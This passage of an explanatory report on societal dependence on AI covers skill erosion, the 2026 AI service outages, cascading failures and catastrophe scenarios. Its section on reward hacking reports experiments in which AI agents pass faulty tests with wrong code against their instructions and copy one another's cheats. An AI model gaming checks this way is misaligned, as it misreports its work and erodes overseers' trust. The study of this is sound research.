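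People can lose routine skills through long disuse too. The Nature feature *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost access to it, they could no longer remember how to do several of their ordinary tasks.

### Learning with AI

Randomised experiments provide more evidence about novices. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) summarises a study of nearly 1,000 high-school pupils by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot that could supply the answers, a second used an AI tutor that encouraged them to work through each problem, and a third had no AI.

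| Result compared with pupils who had no AI | Open chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice scores, with AI available | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam scores, without AI | 17% lower | No significant difference |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools worked very well. The guided tutor avoided the harm, but its users' large gains in practice did not lead to better exam results. The experiment covered particular mathematics lessons and an older model, GPT-4, so the 17% figure may not apply to other subjects or to current tutors.

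Working professionals can also learn less when they use AI for something new. Lenharo describes a trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and asked half to use an AI assistant. The engineers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, and the others averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

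The study had only 52 participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and forgetting the details of one small task does little harm. The result for diagnosing errors is more worrying because engineers who spend their time reviewing AI-written code need this skill, and they may once have learned it by writing code and fixing their own mistakes.

Limited help seems to do less damage. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. In the middle part of the session, some participants could give up a fraction of a point to learn the position of one object. The "AI" was simulated and always right.

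All the groups improved. People without AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute in the final part, when nobody had help, than in the first, compared with 1.66 more for people who had had expensive help and 1.32 more for those who had had cheap help. The difference between cheap help and no help met only a lenient test of statistical significance (one-sided $p$ below 0.10). At the end, all the groups were about equally accurate, and the people who had had cheap help differed mainly in being slower.

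Wu and colleagues also found that the share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help modestly predicted how much they improved, while the number of requests for help did not. This link may not be causal, because motivated people may have both thought for longer and learned more. But it fits the results for pupils who used the guided tutor and for people who asked GPT-5 for hints. AI seems to harm learning most when it replaces a person's own attempt.

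### Evidence that AI can build skill

Sometimes people learn from the AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-service workers whose company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the newer and less skilled workers gained the most. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, workers who had used it kept some of their improvement. Less experienced workers had apparently picked up ways of communicating common among the best workers.

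Tsipursky suggests that a worker who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use the lesson in the next conversation, while a pupil who copies a finished solution gets no such feedback. This is plausible, but neither study tested it directly. The outages were also not randomised, and they show only what workers could do during a short interruption.

Calculators are the most encouraging precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. People once worried about calculators much as they now worry about AI, so these results are a good reason not to assume the worst. Margondai and colleagues add that earlier tools mostly stored information or did sums and left people to compose the thought themselves, whereas generative AI can do the composing too.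 They treat this as a reason AI might be worse for skills, not as proof that it is.

Calculators also differ from AI in being reliable. Someone who enters a sum correctly can depend on the answer, so it matters little if they can no longer work it out on paper.

### When losing a skill is harmless

A person who stops practising one skill may become better at another. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" in their letter about the Polish study. If AI reliably spots growths, an endoscopist could spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this shift becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

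Losing a skill is most likely to be harmless when the tool is reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes do little harm. Satellite navigation largely meets these conditions. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that habitual users have worse spatial memory and that it declines faster over three years. But the tool usually works, and for most drivers an error means only a detour.

Today's AI often does not meet these conditions. Its errors are hard to predict, so people cannot keep up only the skills needed to cover its known weak spots. The same assistant may read, write, calculate and plan for its user, and people need many of those abilities to judge its work. The stakes also vary, because people use the same system for party invitations and medical notes.

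A simple example shows how much the AI's reliability matters. Suppose a bookkeeper uses AI to process 2,000 invoices a year, and each uncaught error costs $500. A bookkeeper who stays in practice catches 80% of the AI's errors, while one who is out of practice catches 40%. Staying in practice takes 40 hours a year, worth $2,000.

| AI's error rate | Errors per year | Extra errors caught by staying in practice | Saving from staying in practice |
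|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 8 | $4,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.8 | $400 |

With these numbers, practice breaks even at an error rate of 0.5%. At 1%, it saves twice what it costs. At 0.1%, it costs five times what it saves, and the firm would do better to let the skill lapse.

Skill loss may matter less over time if AI keeps improving. An employer who expects the error rate to fall from 1% to 0.1% within a year or two has little reason to pay for practice now. In a jagged stall, the error rate would stay at 1%, and the employer would already have let the skill lapse. Employers could all make this mistake at once, since they follow the same forecasts about AI. An experienced bookkeeper could perhaps regain the skill with some retraining, but a firm that had stopped training new bookkeepers would have to wait longer for skilled staff.

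### The supply of future experts

Most of today's experts learned their work before AI could do much of it. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the study of accountants, told Lenharo that AI is taking over basic tasks that early-career workers used to do. Rinta-Kahila thinks future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well, and sees the same danger in accounting and law.

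Fewer people may also enter these professions. Employers who give basic tasks to AI may hire fewer beginners, and students who expect this may choose other subjects. But a fall in entry-level jobs or computer science enrolment would not by itself show that AI was responsible, because employers could be cutting jobs for other reasons and students could be reacting to those cuts.

A drop in enrolment does not necessarily reduce expertise by the same amount. The students who stay away may be the least interested, people can learn to program without a computer science degree, and AI may let each expert do more. If AI tools teach as well as the customer-service assistant apparently did, new recruits could also become competent sooner.

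Whatever the cause, a shortage of experts would take a long time to show. Suppose people in a profession work for 40 years and the profession suddenly halves its intake. After ten years it has only 12.5% fewer members, and just as many people with at least ten years of experience as before. The number of experienced people then begins to fall. If employers restored the old intake at that point, the number would keep falling for another ten years while the new recruits gained experience.

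Each employer has a reason to let others train junior employees. Juniors cost money to supervise, do work that AI may do more cheaply, and can leave for a rival once trained. One firm that hired more of them would barely change the number of experts in the profession ten years later, so the problem is structural even if every firm understands it.

Medicine faces a similar choice about training. In the Norwegian study, AI helped less experienced endoscopists but not experienced ones, so Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees who look for the AI's markings may never learn to search the bowel systematically. The Norwegian trainees did not get worse when they lost the AI, which is somewhat reassuring. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies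 after its removal, and all seven had done at least 100 before the study began, so the result may not hold for doctors who use AI from their first colonoscopy.

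## What happens when AI services go down or are withdrawn?

When an AI service goes down, its users can wait, switch to another service or do the work themselves. So far most work has resumed within hours. A longer loss could do much more damage, because people could no longer wait and the remaining services might not have enough capacity for everyone.

The harm from losing an AI service depends on whether people have a fragile dependence on it. Fragile dependence requires three conditions: people use the service for essential work that cannot wait, the substitutes fail along with it or lack the capacity to take on its users, and people cannot do the work unaided in time. A doctor who uses AI to write up consultations isn't dependent in this way, because the doctor can still type notes. A bank that had replaced its fraud analysts with AI might be, if rival models were also down and it had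 nobody to review thousands of payments by hand.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok, three of the most widely used AI services, had overlapping outages on the morning of 3 September 2026 (Pacific time). The timing comes from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

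| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. But OpenAI says it fixed the routing error at 8:17 and then had a second period of errors. If ChatGPT worked normally in between, the overlap was shorter, though still at least 34 minutes.

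Claude's outage was partial. Pulsetic's copy of Anthropic's log, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), lists seven models with errors, including the most capable ones, and shows that all but two had recovered by 8:25. The small Haiku model seemed to keep working, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down for thousands of users right now*. IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) records that the mid-sized Sonnet 5 also had errors that day, but only for 22 minutes.

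It is less clear what happened to Google's Gemini. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) cites a sharp rise in complaints and failed requests between about 7:45 and 8:15, but Google listed no incident. Chinese models stayed up, and the Chinese developer Zhipu posted "We are still up" on X, according to 快科技's *海外三大AI模型集体宕机近4小时！智谱X平台发文：我们还在线* (2026).

Users lost programming tools and office agents as well as chatbots. The code editor Cursor, which runs on other companies' models, lost some of its features. Tauschek points out that a failed request to an agent can be more disruptive than a failed chat message, because the agent may have spent minutes on the task and made only some of the needed changes. Somebody then has to work out which changes went through before starting again.

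Most of the harm seems to have been delay. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, remarked that the world had surprisingly not stopped, although programmers had to write their own code again.

### Why did they fail together?

Nobody has established a common cause. The overlap could have been a coincidence, the services could have shared some infrastructure, or users leaving one service could have overloaded the next.

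A rough calculation helps assess the first possibility. Suppose that Claude and Grok each have 50 serious outages a year, starting at random times. A Claude outage and a Grok outage would then start within seven minutes of each other about once in 15 years. If all the outages started in office hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, this would happen about once in four years. The near-simultaneous start is therefore unusual but possible.

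ChatGPT's part in the overlap is much easier to explain by chance. If ChatGPT had 50 two-hour outages a year and Claude had 50 three-hour ones, they would overlap between one and six times a year, depending on how much they clustered in office hours. OpenAI has had other faults of its own. In July, it made a configuration change that misrouted internal traffic and disrupted ChatGPT twice in one night.

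The Claude and Grok outages may also be linked. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" for the Memphis outage (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026), and Anthropic is one of them. It rents one data centre, Colossus 1, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Claude users also saw "529 Overloaded" errors (IsDown, *Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026). These errors suggest that Anthropic had too few working servers to handle incoming requests, as one would expect if some rented machines had gone offline.

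But a sudden rush of users could produce the same error, and Anthropic has not blamed Memphis. WIRED notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an outside source for its problems. Given the timing and the lease, a shared cause for Claude and Grok seems more likely than not, but it is unconfirmed. A shared cause would not directly explain OpenAI's routing error.

The big cloud companies are unlikely to have caused the outages. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* (2026) found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were running normally.

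The overload theory began as speculation on X that people who could not use Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT, which then failed under the extra load. This can happen if services have little spare capacity. For example, three services of equal size might each be able to handle 30% more than their usual demand. If one fails and its users split evenly between the other two, demand at each rises by 50%, so both fail too. Software can make this worse by automatically repeating failed requests or sending them to a rival.

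ChatGPT probably has many more users than Claude and Grok combined, so people switching from them would have added relatively little to its traffic. It also ran for more than an hour after they failed. OpenAI has, however, had overload within its own systems. In another outage, one regional copy of a database went offline during maintenance, and OpenAI found that the remaining copies could not handle the full load.

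Overload better explains Gemini's trouble, which began within minutes of ChatGPT's and ended at about the time OpenAI fixed the routing error. Even a small share of ChatGPT's users would add a lot of traffic to another service. The timing is only suggestive, however, because Google has not confirmed that Gemini had an outage.

In June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity went down on the same morning, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024), although Claude and Perplexity recovered before ChatGPT did.

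### Many services, few suppliers

Even if September's overlap was partly chance, AI services do share suppliers. Tauschek describes a fault in one Amazon database system in October 2025 that spread through other Amazon cloud services for more than 14 hours. The fault disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat, whose users may not have known that all three services depended on Amazon.

These connections can also undermine a company's backup plans. In June 2025, a faulty update at Google Cloud caused errors for about three hours. Several Cloudflare services also failed, because one of its storage systems relied on an outside supplier that went down with Google. A customer who had bought from both companies to be safe could have lost both services.

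An AI company can spread its computing across several suppliers, as Anthropic does with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. This makes a total outage less likely, but it can make partial outages more common. If a company rents a quarter of its computers from each of four suppliers and has only 10% more capacity than it needs, a failure at any one supplier leaves it unable to serve everyone.

Suppliers' safeguards can also make an outage worse. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure supplier's maintenance system changed more network equipment than intended on 23 July 2026 and cut off traffic to one region. ChatGPT and Codex had begun to recover when the supplier's automatic defences against cyberattacks started dropping traffic in other regions. Some users had problems for almost seven hours in total, longer than in any of the September outages.

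### Are outages becoming more common?

Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, analysed 3.72 million problem reports from American users about four AI services and two cloud providers. The reports covered 471 days, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026 (summarised in Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). Ookla counted a day as highly disrupted if a service got more than ten times its median number of daily reports for the whole period.

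The number of such days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2. When two services had a bad day on the same date, Ookla counted the date twice.

This overstates how much less reliable the services became, because the number of reports also rises with the number of users. If a service's median is 100 reports a day, a day counts only if it has more than 1,000. An outage that 500 people reported in early 2025 would not count, but if the number of users tripled, the same outage would produce 1,500 reports and would count.

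Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and then grew quickly, so its median for the whole period was probably low compared with its use in 2026. The other three services together had a much smaller increase, from at most 6 highly disrupted days in the first quarter of 2025 to 12 in the first quarter of 2026. ChatGPT's typical number of daily reports fell between April 2025 and April 2026, which suggests it became more reliable.

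Growth in use increases structural risk. If a service has the same number of outages but three times as many people rely on it, each outage interrupts more work.

### Withdrawal by decision

A government or supplier can also withdraw a service deliberately. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days, which is more than 150 times as long as Claude's outage in September.

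The order covered only those two models, so customers could move to an older Claude model or to a rival. Switching would have taken more work the more closely they had fitted their instructions, software and checks to the models they lost. A customer who used Claude to draft emails could switch in minutes, but a company with an agent running part of its business would have to test whether the replacement made different mistakes.

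Engineers can usually estimate when they will fix a fault, but they can't end a withdrawal that a government has ordered, so customers might not know whether to wait a few days or rebuild their systems around another model. A government could also order several companies to withdraw models at once, and then a second American supplier would be little help.

AI companies' own suppliers have similar power. When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Musk reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. Claude's customers could therefore lose some of their service because of a dispute between SpaceX and Anthropic.

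### How losing judgment differs from losing computers

The best-known recent failure of a shared supplier happened on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time, so some organisations took days to recover.

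An AI outage is easier to repair in this respect. The model runs in the provider's data centres, so once engineers fix the fault, nearly all users regain service at once. This probably explains much of why the September outages did so little lasting damage.

A long AI outage could be harder to work around, however. During the CrowdStrike failure, airline staff still knew how to do their jobs but lacked working computers. An insurer that lost its claims-assessment AI might have working computers but nobody who could assess claims. Repairing a computer takes minutes, while training a claims assessor can take months or years. The evidence is mixed on whether AI erodes experienced workers' skills, but a company can also lose those skills by letting the workers go.

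The loss of judgment can also be harder to notice than a crash. A crashed computer shows a blue screen, but a company that switches to a weaker model during an outage keeps processing claims and makes worse decisions. The same could happen if an AI provider updated a model and accidentally made it worse at some kinds of decision. Because the service would stay up, customers might not find out until the bad decisions had done harm.

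### How close is today's dependence to being fragile?

Some organisations already use AI for essential work. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, losing it for a month would seriously slow the company down. But most American workers still did little or none of their work with AI in late 2025, and many of the tasks people give it could wait an afternoon.

On 3 September, someone who had planned to switch from Claude to ChatGPT could not count on ChatGPT for at least half an hour, but other models still worked. Lack of preparation may have been the bigger obstacle. Ticong notes that software built around one company's model can switch automatically only if someone has set this up beforehand. Tauschek adds that models are not interchangeable, so an organisation needs to test a backup on its real work before relying on it.

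The September outages provide the least evidence on whether people could take over, because few had to when they could wait three hours instead. In a longer outage, a lack of staff might be a bigger problem than a lack of skill. If a company's AI answers 10,000 customer queries a day and its remaining staff can answer 1,000, a three-hour outage would leave at most 1,250 unanswered, which the AI could clear soon after it came back. After 19 days, the length of the June withdrawal, the backlog would be 171,000, even if the staff were as skilled as ever.

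Probably few organisations meet all three conditions for fragile dependence today. Software companies that produce far more code than their engineers could write or check by hand seem closest. Neither event in 2026 tested them fully, because the September outages were short and the June withdrawal left other models running. The dangerous case would be losing several leading services at once for weeks.

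In a jagged stall, slower AI developers would probably catch up, making rival models more similar in ability and easier to switch between. Switching would help if a single service failed, but not much if the services failed together. By then, the businesses using them might have had years to cut the staff who could have done the work instead.

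## Could ordinary AI errors add up to a catastrophe?

Ordinary AI errors could plausibly add up to a disaster that kills a million people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is much harder to see how they could end civilisation. Most errors stay small because they affect one task and somebody fixes them. The dangerous ones start a cascade, in which a failure in one place causes failures in others.

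Suppose each failure causes $R$ further failures on average, and each of those does the same. If $R$ is below 1, one error leads on average to a total of

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

failures. That is 2 failures if $R$ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 20 if it is 0.95. At 1 or above, the cascade can keep growing until somebody stops it or nothing is left to break. In a jagged stall, AI systems would keep making errors at the same rate, but people might keep connecting the systems more closely. This would raise $R$, and the effect might be hard to notice until $R$ was close to 1.

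### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. Then a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

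None of these faults was remarkable, but Perrow argued that two properties of the plant made the combination dangerous. Its parts had complex interactions, affecting one another in ways the designers had not planned and the operators could not see. They were also tightly coupled, so each step followed quickly from the last and left little time to work out what was happening. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but usually has time to correct its mistakes. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would eventually have a serious accident however careful its staff were. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, even if they are rare.

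The usual remedies have drawbacks. Each added safety device is another part that can interact with the others. When interactions are complex, people on the spot also need freedom to improvise, but tightly coupled systems need drilled, centrally set responses. Perrow doubted that any organisation could meet both needs.

Delegating work to AI can increase both complexity and coupling. If an AI system drafts a patient's notes and a doctor reads them the next day, the doctor has time to catch a wrong dose. But if a second AI agent orders drugs from the notes within seconds and a third adjusts the hospital's stock, the mistake can affect the drug order and the stock before anybody reads the notes.

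Perrow's main critics were researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they studied organisations, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. They called these "high-reliability organisations". Carrier crews followed a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but when the deck got busy, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions. Even a junior sailor could halt landings. The crews trained constantly, several people watched the same operation, and officers rewarded sailors for reporting their own mistakes. The carriers are evidence against Perrow's view that an organisation can't combine central control with improvisation.

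The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to support the Berkeley group's theory, but Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder that was probably a bear and raised the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

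Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a long run without accidents may just mean that the accident has not happened yet. There is also no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and Perrow accepted that most accidents have simpler causes. The theory is still useful for identifying which uses of AI could turn a small error into a large one. The Berkeley research shows that good organisation can reduce the danger, but doing so took a lot of staff and constant practice. An organisation that adopts AI to save labour may be reluctant to pay for either.

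### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-studied cascade among automated systems happened in finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. The sequence below comes from a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

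| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose software usually holds positions only briefly, bought some of the contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | These traders began selling too, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. |
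| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The price then stabilised and began to recover. |
| 2:45–3:00 | The trouble spread to individual shares, some of which changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. |
| About 3:00 | Most prices were back near their normal levels. |

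The mutual fund's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. That rule normally stops a big seller from overwhelming a quiet market. But when high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, trading volume rose without any new long-term buyers, and the program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, for example, the program's target would rise from 900 a minute to 2,700.

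Many firms trading individual shares had set their software to pause when prices moved strangely, in case the data were wrong. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many did it at once, few buyers remained. Some sell orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that nobody expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

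People still disagree about what caused the crash. CME, which owns the futures exchange, argued that the mutual fund's orders were too small a share of trading to explain it. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that day and cancelling them to mislead other traders, and he later pleaded guilty. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied the trading records and concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. The automatic responses of many firms amplified the crash, whatever started it.

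Regulators then banned stub quotes and introduced trading pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300 of these pauses, which made it hard to price funds that held the paused shares. Perrow would have expected a safeguard to cause this kind of trouble. But another safeguard, a five-second trading pause, stopped the fall in futures in 2010.

### Would AI traders fail together?

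Traders can also lose money together because they have made the same choices. In August 2007, several investment funds that used similar mathematical models to pick shares lost heavily over three days. Khandani and Lo, who analysed the episode, suggested that one or more funds had sold their holdings in a hurry. This would have pushed down the prices of shares that the other funds also held, so those funds would have lost money and had to sell too, even if no model had malfunctioned.

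The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make firms' trading and lending more alike. It also warned of dependence on a few suppliers. In April 2025, the Bank of England said that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, lend too much at the same time and then cut back together. AI trading systems might also learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely.

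There is little sign so far that AI has caused the kind of crisis these warnings describe. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms used AI, but only 2% of their AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The share of fully autonomous uses has probably risen since.

One experiment is mildly reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025), at the US Federal Reserve, gave language models a task previously used to study herding in people. Each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value and can see earlier trades. People sometimes ignore their own clue and follow the crowd. The language models did this less often, although telling them to maximise profit could lead them to herd.

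But AI traders could all sell at the same moment without copying one another, if they misread the same news in the same way. Since different companies' models often share errors, this may be a bigger concern than herding.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI agents that can see one another's work may pass on bad habits directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and predictions beforehand. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code that merely satisfied the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test,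 usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the instructions included one sentence mentioning that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) cheated.

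Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that seeing a cheat may show an agent how to get past the test as well as make cheating seem allowed. A "rejected" label removes the apparent permission but leaves the method visible.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings.

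Vaid ran experiments that controlled exactly what each agent saw. Together, they show that copying can spread cheating among agents that rarely cheat alone. They are much stronger evidence of contagion than the 44% figure, which is weak evidence by itself because agents might cheat alongside their neighbours if something about the problem made them all more likely to cheat.

These experiments show much less about how often this happens in real work. Every task was a programming problem that an agent could not pass honestly, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The networks also contained only one model. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested separately, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Even GPT-5.6 Luna did not always spread the behaviour, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the network experiment.

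Restarting with a fresh agent also reduced cheating. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Projects that keep one long conversation or a shared memory may therefore be more prone to cheating than those that start afresh.

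Choosing a particular developer would not guarantee that a company avoided the problem. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In another study, by Paglieri and colleagues, agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no tools to stop it spreading.

The fault in Vaid's experiments began as an ordinary mistake, one wrong value in a test file. The automatic check then rewarded agents for matching it. Something similar could happen in an office where AI agents prepare invoices and an outdated rule rejects the correct tax rate. If one agent enters the wrong rate to get an invoice through, others that see the accepted invoice may copy that rate.

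### Disaster from mediocre AI

"Slopworld 2035", a story with an accompanying analysis that titotal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, is the most detailed scenario in which unreliable AI causes a global catastrophe. It begins when a company named Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of the architects with a chatbot. A property developer uses the chatbot to design an apartment block. The design has no boiler room and puts the basement in the wrong place for the pipes, and the residents get mould and huge cooling bills. But the design is so cheap that the developer still makes a larger profit than usual, and other developers follow.

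In one scenario, investors have put so much money into AI that companies need it to replace experts whether or not it can do their jobs. Architects, academics and doctors who object seem to be only protecting their incomes. Schools and universities employ fewer teachers, and people get their opinions from chatbots. The remaining experts spend their time fixing AI mistakes, until there are too few experts left to fix them. Planes crash after most air traffic controllers lose their jobs, and blackouts become common.

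Finally, a Vastum executive in charge of military reform asks a language model for advice and adds AI to the American nuclear warning system. An AI code checker finds no errors, and the system performs well in over a million hours of simulated scenarios. Somebody connects it to the launch system. A few months later it mistakes a mass of escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

Even a perfect record in those simulations would have been weak evidence of safety. If a system has no false alarms in a million hours, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about three per million hours, or one every 38 years, at 95% confidence. That limit holds only if the simulations resemble the real world, and presumably none of them included the balloons.

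The last step causes nearly all the deaths, and a reckless government could take it without the preceding years of decline. The decline matters because it removes the people who would have objected to connecting the system or questioned its alarm.

In the analysis, titotal calls the scenario very unlikely. It requires better AI than existed in 2025 and a public far more willing to accept it. Many people already distrust technology companies, so titotal would expect a backlash and new regulation long before the end of the story. The plot therefore only works if a small group of wealthy people gains enough power to ignore public opinion. titotal also warns that readers of fiction suspend their disbelief, so a story is a poor way to convey probabilities.

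But titotal finds the scenario more plausible than the usual stories of AI takeover, because it could happen with much less capable AI, even if that AI is trying to help. The danger remains even though real AI has since improved far more than it does in the story. It only requires people to trust AI more than its abilities warrant, which could happen with a very good system that still fails occasionally.

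The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a more general version in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A "decisive" risk is a sudden catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligent system. An "accumulative" risk builds up as many smaller harms weaken society, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. These harms include manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption, so deliberate misuse plays a larger part than in "Slopworld", where most people believe in what they are doing.

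Both accounts depend on damage accumulating faster than people repair it. Suppose AI causes 10 units of damage a year, and each year society repairs half of the damage left from previous years. The total levels off at 20 units. If society repairs only a tenth each year, it levels off at 100. A constant stream of small harms therefore need not lead to collapse. It becomes much more dangerous if the harms also reduce recovery capacity, the ability of people and institutions to notice a failure, take over and repair the damage. In "Slopworld", the loss of experts reduces this capacity, but the evidence that AI erodes experienced workers' skills is still mixed.

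### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy worldwide.

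The experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks. The table shows the five risks they expected to be most severe on average.

| Risk | Average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
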